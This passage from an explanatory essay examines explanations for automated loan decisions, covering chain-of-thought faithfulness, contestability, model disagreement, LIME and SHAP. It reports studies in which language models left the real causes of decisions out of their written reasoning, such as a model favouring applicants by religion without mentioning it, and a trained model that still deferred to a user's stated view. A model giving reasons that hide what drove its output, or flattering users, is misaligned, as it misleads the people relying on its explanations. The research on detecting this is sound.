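Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. John Zerilli and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2019 about the comparison with human decision-makers. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumptions that AI must be more transparent than people and that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. A loan officer may sincerely say she refused an applicant because of his debts when she was really reacting to his accent. People generally accept such accounts, so it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate model for being opaque.

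Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer three replies in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They defend the narrower demand that a language model's written reasoning should be faithful if people treat it as an explanation.

Their first reply is that others can cross-examine people in critical fields using direct evidence such as official documents, while developers and users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but the difference isn't permanent. The bank can rerun a model on the same file with lower debts to see whether the answer changes, which it can't do with the loan officer, who remembers the first file.

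Barez and colleagues also point out that people are not normally trained to separate their real thoughts from what they say, whereas training can lead a language model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue an objective that never appears in its written reasoning. An employer's lawyers may teach managers which reasons are safe to put in a rejection letter, so the contrast is not absolute. But a manager's colleagues and history make her motives easier to guess than a model's, and one model can write the reasons for every refusal a bank issues.

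Finally, they reply that law and morality forbid us to inspect people's thoughts at will, for example with lie detectors, but nothing comparable protects a model's internal computations. We may therefore require more of models than of people. However, Barez and colleagues concede that the most detailed methods of inspection scale poorly, and even the small models that Gao and colleagues built to be readable took a long time to interpret.

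These replies justify a stricter standard for a model's stated reasons when someone relies on them. London could accept all three replies and still say that a hospital should rely on trials instead. The complaint about double standards also does not show that the standard for machines should be as low as the one for people. Jongepier and Keymolen also want one standard for both, but theirs requires people to give explanations too.

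## The view that generative models can explain their own recommendations

A language model can write out reasons for whatever it recommends, so it may already seem to meet the demand for explanations. Debevoise argues that, for most decisions made with generative AI, organisations can now explain as much as people expect of a human decision-maker. The firm compares a language model to the immune system. Nobody can trace every interaction of genes, cells and viruses behind an illness, but a patient can accurately say that they were run down and caught a virus at a party, and a doctor can treat the illness without knowing more.

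What counts as an explanation is less clear for a written memo than for a score. A typical scoring model returns the same number for the same file, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same file can lead to a different memo or even a different recommendation. *Explainable Generative AI* (Kumarage and Saarela, 2026), a review of 63 articles, found that researchers mostly borrow or adapt methods designed for older kinds of AI. These include LIME and SHAP, two common ways of computing feature attributions. Both can give unstable results when the model's output varies from run to run.

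Kumarage and Saarela think an explanation should account for the range of outputs a model tends to produce rather than a single output. In the loan example, the bank might report that the model recommended refusal in 19 of 20 runs on the applicant's file, but in only 2 of 20 when her debts were 4,000. The review contains little evidence on how well existing methods work, because some studies did not evaluate their explanations and many others measured the model's performance instead. It leaves out preprints and anything published after April 2025, so it misses newer work on training models to explain themselves.

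A bank that uses a language model to write credit memos could offer five things as an explanation: steps written before the answer, reasons requested afterwards, cited sources, a record of the process, and measurements of the model's internal computation.

### Steps and reasons the model writes

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. The bank can therefore instruct the model to work through the file before it recommends anything. The model might write that debts of 11,000 are heavy, that one year in a job adds to the risk, and that the bank should refuse. These written steps may have influenced the recommendation, but they can't show that nothing else did. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, point out that even when a model needs its written steps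 to solve a problem, the steps may leave out some of the information it uses.

The bank can also ask for reasons once it has the recommendation. The model then writes new text, using both the file and the recommendation as input. The loan officer gets possible arguments for refusing the loan and can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a guarantor would make a difference. But these reasons came after the recommendation, so they can't have influenced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a language model has no access to the process that generated its output.

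A model's account of itself may still contain some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that observers predicted a model's behaviour slightly better from its own explanations than from those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced 30 to 36 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy, compared with 28 to 33 percent for the other models' explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from content that another capable model could have supplied.

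### Sources and records

A system can search the bank's documents, add the passages it finds to the model's input, and have the model cite them. The memo's debt figure might link to the credit report, and its argument for refusing the loan might link to the lending policy. With citations, the officer knows where to check a claim and can spot invented facts more easily. But citations can't show whether the cited passage affected the recommendation, or whether the model left out a passage that favoured the applicant. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe models that gave the same answer even after researchers had removed the relevant words from the input.

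The bank could test a citation by deleting the cited passage and running the model again. A highlight explanation, one of the forms Sun studies, can apply this test to single words by marking those whose removal changes the output most. However, scores for single words can miss the effect of words that matter only in combination.

Ordinary software can also record the whole process, including the instructions, the documents the model received, the searches and calculations it ran with other programs, and any changes staff made to the memo. Debevoise calls this "process explainability" and uses the AI-generated picture at the top of its own article as an example. The firm could disclose that a colleague worked on the picture with ChatGPT for 20 minutes on 16 July 2025, along with every prompt, every version and the final approval, but it could not explain why the model used that font or those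 colours.

For the refused loan, the record would show what information the system had and what people did with it. An auditor might find that a search of the credit register had failed, or that the model had received last year's debt figure. Because the model doesn't write the record, it is more dependable than the memo, but the record can't show how the model weighed the information. Kumarage and Saarela expect regulators and auditors to want records of this kind. They don't settle how much detail a system can keep without harming privacy or slowing the model down.

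### Measurements of the model's internal computation

Researchers can also look for causes inside the network. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers run it again with "Rome" in place of "Paris", copy the activations from one place in that run into the same place in the Paris run, and see whether the answer changes to "Italy". If it does, that part of the network carries information about which country the city belongs to.

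For the loan memo, a researcher could run the model on a version of the applicant's file with debts of 4,000, then copy the activations from one part of the network into a run on her real file. If the recommendation changed to approval, her debts would have affected it through that part of the network. The bank could more easily find out whether debts matter at all by changing the figure in the file and running the model again.

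Internal measurements are more useful when testers cannot change one trait in the input without affecting others. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the model treats applicants differently by ethnicity. Replacing an applicant's name may also change what the model infers about her age or social class. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests, which change the input and observe the output, can mix up such effects, and that separating them would require other methods. They cite earlier research that traced similar biases to a model's internal representations of demographic traits.

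Few banks could do this work themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers and the results make sense only to specialists. A bank that uses another company's model over the internet normally lacks that access. A bank could instead ask the developer or a specialist auditor to investigate a particular suspicion and report the result in plain language. The investigation could show that ethnicity influenced a recommendation, but the loan officer would still have to decide whether the loan was a good one.

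### Reasons a reader can check

People who think written reasons are enough can accept all these limits, because an argument can be sound whatever produced it. Suppose a model suggests that a patient has an underactive thyroid and cites her tiredness, weight gain and a blood test result typical of the condition. The doctor can check these reasons against a textbook, look up the test result and repeat the test. If the diagnosis holds up, it hardly matters for this patient whether the model reached it from those findings or from a quirk of its training data.

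Herrewijnen and colleagues propose building systems around this kind of checking. The model would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also generate arguments for different sides, so a bank might request a memo in favour of approving the loan alongside the one against. They have not tested this proposal.

Such checking works best when the reader can verify every premise and the premises settle the question. The loan memo meets only the first condition. An officer can compare the debts with the credit report, but cannot look up in a textbook whether debts of 11,000 and one year in a job make a borrower too risky. The memo might also leave out ten years of punctual repayments. Its recommendation could then be wrong even if every sentence in it were true.

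On hard tasks, the written steps are more likely to be part of the cause of the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues cite researchers who argue that models need to write out their steps when a task is complex enough. Suppose a small firm applies for a loan and submits three years of accounts. If the model adds up the firm's debts in writing and uses the total later, a mistake in the total could well change the recommendation, so an officer who finds the mistake has probably found a real cause. The individual applicant's file is much simpler, and a model could recommend refusal from her two figures without writing any steps.

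Like Zerilli and colleagues, Debevoise argues that people's explanations of their own decisions meet no higher standard. But the firm also says that a language model's explanation of its own output is almost certainly inaccurate. When it compares an AI tool that scores résumés with a human reviewer, it simply assumes that the tool can name the two factors that weighed most, though whether a language model can do this reliably is the point in dispute.

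### Training stated reasons to match behaviour

Developers may be able to train models to give more accurate reasons. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Create pairs of related questions. In one version of the method, both questions are the same, but one includes a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer.
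2. Run the model on both questions and keep its written reasoning and answers.
3. Show a second model the question with the hint, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict what the first model answered without the hint. If the prediction is correct, count the reasoning as faithful.
4. Have the first model rewrite reasoning that failed this test so that it states the hint's influence. Keep the new version only if it passes.
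5. Train the first model to produce reasoning like the examples that passed and to avoid the kind that failed, then repeat from the second step.

Before training, on problems that asked whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected only 12 percent of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 percent, and it wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint that the researchers had left out of the training. Telling a model to give faithful reasoning, without training it, helped much less.

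In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and added that the answer was probably no. Before training, the model answered no on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The method rewards the model for reporting an influence accurately, so a trained model may give in to that influence as often as before. Even so, the report could be useful. If a memo stated that the recommendation followed a branch manager's note and that the figures alone favoured approval, the officer could ignore the note.

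The method helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training on such pairs improved the second model's predictions by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of problems, the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on hints did not help with these ordinary changes. This matters for lending because the bank mostly wants to know how a recommendation depends on debts and job history, which are ordinary parts of the file.

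Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied something closer to a credit decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on the choices of 100 imaginary people, including Macbeth, who was choosing a condo. Each person gave random weights to five features, such as ceiling height, and the training examples never stated these weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, the answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from the models' choices, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Models without this training scored close to zero, so the trained models could not have guessed the weights from common tastes.

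Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, which raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained, so a bank could not safely use such reports to tell an applicant which factor decided her case.

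Pres and colleagues point out that developers can also train a model's recommendations to match its explanations. If a model states that it ignores religion but its recommendations vary with religion, developers can train it to ignore religion. A bank would often prefer this, since an accurate report of discrimination would still leave it with a discriminatory model. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers, so developers would also have to reward useful ones.

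### When the decision-maker needs the cause

An officer can find out whether a recommendation is defensible by checking the memo's argument, but she can't predict what the model would recommend for a slightly different file unless she knows what caused the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example from lending in which the argument didn't reveal the cause. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It never cited religion as a factor.

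An officer who saw only one of the two applications could have checked the ratio and found the argument reasonable. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religious detail changed the decision, it appeared in the model's reasoning only about 12 percent of the time.

If an independent test can settle the matter, as a repeated blood test might, a doctor can often act without knowing why the model suggested a diagnosis. A bank needs to know what caused the model's recommendation when the facts could reasonably support either answer, because something the memo leaves out may have determined the recommendation. It also needs to know the cause if it relies on the same model for thousands of files, since a hidden preference can affect many applicants even if each memo looks sound. Finally, the bank needs to know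 the cause before it tells an applicant that the memo's reasons led to her refusal, unless an officer independently refused the loan for those reasons.

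## The view that decisions must be justified and open to challenge

Some lawyers and philosophers want decision-makers to defend their decisions, and to reverse them when an affected person shows that the defence fails. They think explanation is the wrong thing to ask for, because showing what caused a decision doesn't show that it was right.

### Reaching a decision and defending it

Górski's comparison with judges relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a result, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning that supports it. A judge's intuitions and biases belong to the first, while the law and evidence in the written judgment belong to the second. Attributions and counterfactuals describe only how a model reached its output. In earlier research that Górski took part in, software marked the passages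 in texts that mattered most to an AI system. Lawyers who were given these texts struggled to make sense of the markings, because they normally work with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

He also compares a credit score to the opinion of an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from such opinions, but a judge can't justify a ruling just by saying that an expert has settled the matter. A bank that relies on a score to refuse credit should likewise set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal.

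Górski finds a duty to justify decisions in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. He argues that consumers can't use their rights to respond and ask for a review unless they have arguments to answer. A technical explanation alone would be a "regulatory fiction" that formally complies with the law but gives consumers nothing to act on.

This reading suits the purpose of the article but goes beyond its words, which require the lender only to explain the assessment, not to prove it right. Górski acknowledges that people have called similar readings "creative". A duty to justify is also weak because a good lawyer can write a respectable defence of almost any refusal afterwards, including one that the model reached because of the applicant's age. The applicant therefore still needs a faithful account of the procedure, which the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*,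 and a way to show that the lender's defence is wrong.

### What counts as a wrong decision

To show that a decision was wrong, people need a standard to measure it against. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

- the normatively correct decision: d\*(i) = y(i)
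- the epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- the actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

In the loan case, y(i) is 1 if applicant i would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is the one the bank would make if it knew in advance whether she would repay. The true facts about her are x, and p(x) is the real chance that someone with those facts repays. The threshold τ, here 0.72, reflects how much risk the bank accepts. When it decides, the bank has only its model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, either of which may be wrong.

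If 61 of every 100 people with the applicant's record repay their loans, refusing all 100 is correct under the bank's policy, but the 61 refusals of people who would have repaid are normatively wrong.

These standards are the bank's own. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision-maker's principles "ethical" only in the sense that it has committed itself to them, so an applicant can't use this framework to argue that 0.72 is too strict. They see this as a practical advantage, because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation a bank will find it hard to reject its own policy. But the framework doesn't cover disputes about the rules themselves, which are much of what Vredenburgh wants people to be able to challenge.

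### Why explanations reveal errors only nearby

Many researchers expect people to contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on three popular explanation methods. They argue that even when common sense is right, the comparison shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere among cases like the applicant's.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the expectation that very similar people should get the same decision. In one study, a decision tree trained on a standard set of 1,000 German loan records refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Suppose, to simplify a proof from the same study, that a model doubles every chance of repayment below 0.5 and the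 bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5. Someone with a true chance of 0.20 scores 0.40, and someone with a true chance of 0.26 scores 0.52. The bank approves the second person when it should have refused both.

LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made repayment more likely. If asking for more actually makes repayment less likely, as common sense suggests, and the weighted sum fits the model closely, then at least one of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong. Every decision about those applicants could still be right. In another of their examples, people's true chances rise from 0.55 to 0.65 while the model's estimates fall from 0.9 to 0.7. All these figures are above the threshold of 0.5, so the model correctly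 approves everyone.

The third method, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that almost always determine the model's decision for similar people. A second tree refused all 83 applicants in its training data who had certain checking accounts and wanted loans for more than 31 months. If an expert knows that certain savings are a sufficient reason to approve such long loans, then the tree wrongly refused the ten applicants who had those savings. A refused applicant who is not one of the ten learns only about other people's cases. An applicant who is one of the ten can show that her refusal was wrong, but she could have shown this from the expert's rule and her savings record without the explanation.

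Almost every model makes some errors, so an error in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a particular refusal. The German example may also make such errors look easier to find than they are in practice. The first tree was right for only 68 percent of applicants, while a bank that approved everyone would have been right for 70 percent.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. One is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. Suppose the bank trains two more models in the same way as the first, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. They are just as accurate overall, but they score the applicant 0.74 and 0.76, so both would approve her. For a model drawn at random from such a group,

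chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Two of the three models approve her and one refuses her, so at least one model is wrong whichever decision is correct. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore at least one third. This estimate is rough because it uses only three models, and the bank must not look at her file when choosing them.

Another ground for challenging the refusal is an error in the applicant's record. Suppose she has repaid a loan of 7,000 that is still on file, so her true debts are 4,000. The bank's own model scores the corrected file 0.75, which is enough for a loan. The proof that the refusal was therefore wrong assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right facts, whereas the first ground depends on the possibility that it doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank could reject this assumption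 only by questioning the model it relies on. This is a good argument against the bank, but it doesn't prove that she would repay. She also can't simply add the two grounds together, because if the other models scored the uncorrected file, the bank has to correct her debts first and then run all three models again.

The last ground is evidence the model didn't use. Suppose a guarantor has promised to repay the loan if the applicant can't, but the model has no input for guarantors. If 61 percent of loans to people like her are repaid, but 85 percent of those with a guarantor are, then the refusal is wrong given all the available facts, even though it is correct given the facts the model used. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal here to the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that people should base their beliefs on everything they know.

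They also offer a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they have more evidence. If every mistake counts equally, this is guaranteed only when the decision threshold is 0.5. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a 0.73 chance of repaying. A bank that approves anyone with a chance above 0.72 lends to them all and makes 27 bad loans. New evidence splits the applicants into 50 with a chance of 0.76 and 50 with a chance of 0.70. The bank now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, and still makes 12 bad loans to the first. Its mistakes rise from 27 to 47.

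But a threshold of 0.72 makes sense only if a bad loan costs the bank about 2.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower. With the bank's mistakes weighted this way, their total cost falls from about 69 to 66. So more evidence helps by the bank's measure of harm, but the 35 people it wrongly refused might measure harm differently.

The guarantor ground is also the hardest to apply. If the model's training data didn't mention guarantors, nobody has the 85 percent figure, and the applicant has to persuade the bank that the guarantee matters enough. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the applicant and the bank to negotiate. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model predicts poorly or her case is especially uncertain.

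### Whether disagreement should always reverse a decision

The three scores don't determine what the bank should do. A majority vote among the models would approve the applicant, but their average score of 0.70 would lead to a refusal. The limit of one third doesn't determine it either, because it applies to a model drawn at random. If refusal is correct, the two models that approve her are wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medical diagnosis, also distinguishes a wrong prediction from one that an equally valid model would have made differently.

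A rule that any disagreement reverses a refusal would also affect many decisions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement about one person with the same fraction, called the conflict ratio, which runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. The paper compares over two million simple decision trees that predict reoffending on the COMPAS data with similar accuracy. For 52 percent of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. With only 500 models, the figure was still 48 percent. Under a rule of automatic reversal, the number of overturned decisions could only grow as people trained more models, and in lending the bank's effective threshold for approving loans would keep falling.

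Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend instead that a human examine cases with a high conflict ratio, a practice that goes beyond what the AI Act requires. The reviewer can't tell from the ratio alone whether most models approved or refused the loan applicant, because it would also be one third if two had refused her and one had approved her.

Always deciding in the person's favour may still be reasonable in some settings. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built alternative models from more than 17,500 releases and found that the models disagreed much less than they could have in theory. Giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigned worked well as a remedy for arbitrariness. This policy does less harm when models rarely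 disagree, but it can only add to the number of reoffenders the tool misses, and an outside audit had already found that RisCanvi missed many.

A bank could also try to remove the disagreement. If two models differ substantially over a whole group of applicants, at least one must be wrong about that group, and the bank can use past outcomes to find out which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly took the pair of models that disagreed most, found which had predicted worse where they differed, and corrected it if doing so reduced its error on held-out data. Among 25 models for predicting income, this cut the rate of disagreement by 99.67 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. On the COMPAS data, the reduction was similar, and accuracy fell by less than 1 percent.

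This method needs outcomes for the people the models disagree about, and the bank mostly lacks those outcomes for applicants it would refuse. Models that agree can also share a mistake, as Haghighat and colleagues point out, or agree for bad reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which two credit models made identical predictions, though one was influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history. Their conflict ratio would have been zero, so it would not have revealed this difference.

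Disagreement between models is therefore a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it automatically. The case for reversal is strong when most of a properly chosen set of models would approve the applicant and the bank can't give a good reason for preferring the model that refused her.

### Recourse and challenge need different information

Huang and Grote require less of the affected person than Freiesleben and colleagues do. They distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and say contestability requires only the first. By that standard, the German applicant's strange jump at 1,382 might be useful, because it gives a loan officer good reason to look again even though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

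Huang and Grote distinguish contestability, which concerns a past decision, from recourse, which concerns the next one, and from justification. They use "justification" to mean a defence of using the model at all, for everyone it affects, whereas Górski uses it to mean the defence of a single decision. The distinction matters because a model can be justified in Huang and Grote's sense and still be wrong about a particular person.

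Recourse and contestability also require different counterfactuals. Advice about recourse has to concern things people can change, while a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age. Huang and Grote think a rejected job applicant may have enough grounds to contest the decision if he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, even if some smaller change would also have got him one. This is an exception to the argument that explanations reveal only nearby errors, because that argument concerns accuracy and his complaint is that race counted at all.

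The employer is unlikely to volunteer that counterfactual and could disclose a more harmless one instead. There may also be many counterfactuals to test. If a model accepts only white men, changing only the race or only the sex of a woman who is not white would still leave her rejected, so somebody would have to test changing both. The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of characteristics, and five characteristics give 31, counting those that change only one.

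Counterfactuals may not reveal other faults, or may reveal them only to an expert. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern generally makes sense, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but she might receive one about something else. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

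Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing, which they call "what-if access". The loan applicant could enter debts of 4,000, see the score rise to 0.75, and send the bank proof that she had repaid the loan. She could use her other queries to test any trait she suspected was counting against her. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data from the answers, but she might run out of queries before she finds the fault.

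### Who has to do the work

The main objection to relying on challenges is that they burden the person the decision has already harmed. Huang and Grote accept that the affected person has to detect the error. They compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows her own life better than anyone but can't tell which details matter. They suggest that caseworkers help people choose their queries, as Vredenburgh also proposed. This would help, but counterfactuals were attractive because they cost little, and using caseworkers would lose much of that advantage.

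The burden of challenging a decision depends on the ground for the challenge. The bank can run several models on every application without the applicant doing anything. It can send each refused applicant the data it used, so she only has to read it and notice the repaid loan. She may be the only one who knows about the guarantor, but the bank could at least ask her. The objection is therefore strongest against a bank that waits for complaints. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation about AI in courts, argues for building the means of challenge into a system during development, rather than treating challenge as a mere procedural right. It values challenges partly because they correct errors and partly because they respect people's dignity, and the second reason applies even when a challenge fails.

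Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers would also face burdens. Training extra models, answering queries and reading new evidence could be expensive, and access to the model could expose trade secrets. They reply that without such support the right to contest may become meaningless, and that an organisation that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. That reply is fair for a mortgage, but for a phone contract at 10 euros a month, a caseworker's time could cost more than the contract is worth, and checking the record may be all that anyone can reasonably expect.

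Individual challenges also correct only the files of people who complain. If the applicant proves that a repaid loan stayed on her file, the bank should check other files for the same error. Otherwise, challenges mainly benefit people with the time and confidence to object.

### When a language model wrote the recommendation

A language model has no fixed threshold, so it may be impossible to tell whether a refusal it recommends follows the bank's policy. The applicant can't use any of the three grounds until the bank states what the model is predicting and how much risk the bank will accept.

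A single model can then give conflicting answers from run to run. A bank may be unable to prevent this, because OpenAI offered no setting to fix the random choices of its model GPT-5.2, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports. Differently structured prompts can also lead one model to answer a particular question differently, which *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls "prompt multiplicity" when the prompts are about equally accurate overall. Its definition covers multiple-choice questions, so the bank could apply it by recording only whether each memo recommends approval or refusal. If six of ten equally accurate prompts led to refusal and four to approval, the conflict ratio would be 0.4. An officer should then decide the case afresh instead of relying on whichever memo the bank generated first.

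A wrong record is as easy to correct as before, but measuring its effect requires running the file many times with the error and many times without it. How a tester words a change can also affect the result. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated three sets of variations for a hiring task, all nine influences they examined kept the same direction, but the advantage from speaking Spanish ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. An applicant who can run only a handful of queries on one file could not detect an effect that small.

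A language model may be able to take the guarantor into account more easily, because it can read the guarantor's letter without a special input for it. But nobody would know how much weight the model gave the letter, and the model might respond to confident writing rather than to the guarantor's ability to pay.

Górski thinks language models could in principle write the justifications he wants, using the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. Because such models can invent facts, he is working on an added layer of logical rules for common credit cases. These rules could catch a memo that misapplies the lending policy. They would be less useful when the policy leaves room for judgment, since the same model could probably write equally convincing memos for and against the loan. Someone at the bank would still have to decide which memo was right, and the applicant would need to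 see its factual claims to dispute them.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, an applicant may have to show both that the memo was arbitrary and that it influenced the officer. Huang and Grote set such cases aside as too complicated for their account, because an officer can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to test for a model's influence on human decisions across many cases. In a field experiment on selective college admissions, researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw, to measure whether the choice of model changed the outcome. A bank could do the same with memos from two equally accurate prompts.

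## Whether explanations added afterwards show what a model did

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search are the best-known ways to explain a single output of a black-box model. All three change the input, run the model again and record its actual output. Researchers disagree about how much these outputs show about the model and how much the explanation depends on the chosen settings.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For the refused loan applicant, it would work like this:

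1. Make thousands of altered copies of her file, for example with lower debts or more years in the job.
2. Run the bank's model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles her real file.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few factors that best matches the model's scores, counting the closest copies most.
5. Report how strongly each factor counts in that sum.

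In symbols, LIME looks for the sum g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's score for the altered file z, π(z) is the weight of that file, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many factors. The weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D(x, z) is the distance between z and the real file x. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

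The four known scores in the loan case are enough for a small version of LIME, in which each factor takes either the applicant's value or the typical applicant's. If σ is very large, all four files count equally, and the sum subtracts 0.12 for her debts and 0.07 for her short time in the job. If σ is very small, the file in which both factors change hardly counts, and the figures become 0.14 and 0.09. Both answers are right, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. LIME also draws its altered files at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this makes the explanation uncertain.

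### SHAP and the choice of reference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the factors in the file, and the payoff is the gap between the applicant's score and the score of some reference. The share of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

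where n is the number of factors and the sum covers every group S of factors that leaves out i. To get f(S), the bank runs the model with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of a factor over every order in which someone could change the factors one by one.

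With two factors there are only two orders. Starting from the typical applicant, who scores 0.80, they produce the shares of 0.12 and 0.07 given in the first section:

| | Debts | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if changed first | 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 | 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05 |
| Effect if changed second | 0.61 − 0.75 = −0.14 | 0.61 − 0.70 = −0.09 |
| Shapley value (average) | −0.12 | −0.07 |

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up a share for each factor, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's output, a missing factor must get a share of zero, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much in every combination with the others. This result makes SHAP look less arbitrary than its rivals, but it applies only after someone has decided what it means for a factor to be missing.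 The bank's model can't score a file with no debt figure, so SHAP must fill the gap with a value from the reference.

Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who has debts of 11,000, has eight years in the job and scores 0.70. The two have the same debts, so debts get a share of 0, and her time in the job gets the whole gap of −0.09.

| Reference | Reference score | Debts | Time in job | Main reason |
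|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts 4,000, eight years | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.07 | Debts |
| Debts 11,000, eight years | 0.70 | 0 | −0.09 | Time in job |
| Debts 4,000, one year | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0 | Debts |
| Equal mix of the first two | 0.75 | −0.06 | −0.08 | Time in job |

In practice SHAP usually averages over a group of past applicants, as in the last row. The bank could therefore change the main reason given for the refusal just by including more people with heavy debts in that group. The model, the file and the score would stay the same, and the applicant, who never sees the reference group, would have no way of knowing.

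The person who scores 0.70 would also be refused, so comparing the applicant with him explains why she did worse than another unsuccessful applicant, not why she was refused. People the bank approved would be a more sensible reference. But the official commentary on American credit notices accepts either the average for people who narrowly passed or the average for all applicants, and the two could produce different reasons.

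### Counterfactual search

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by searching for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

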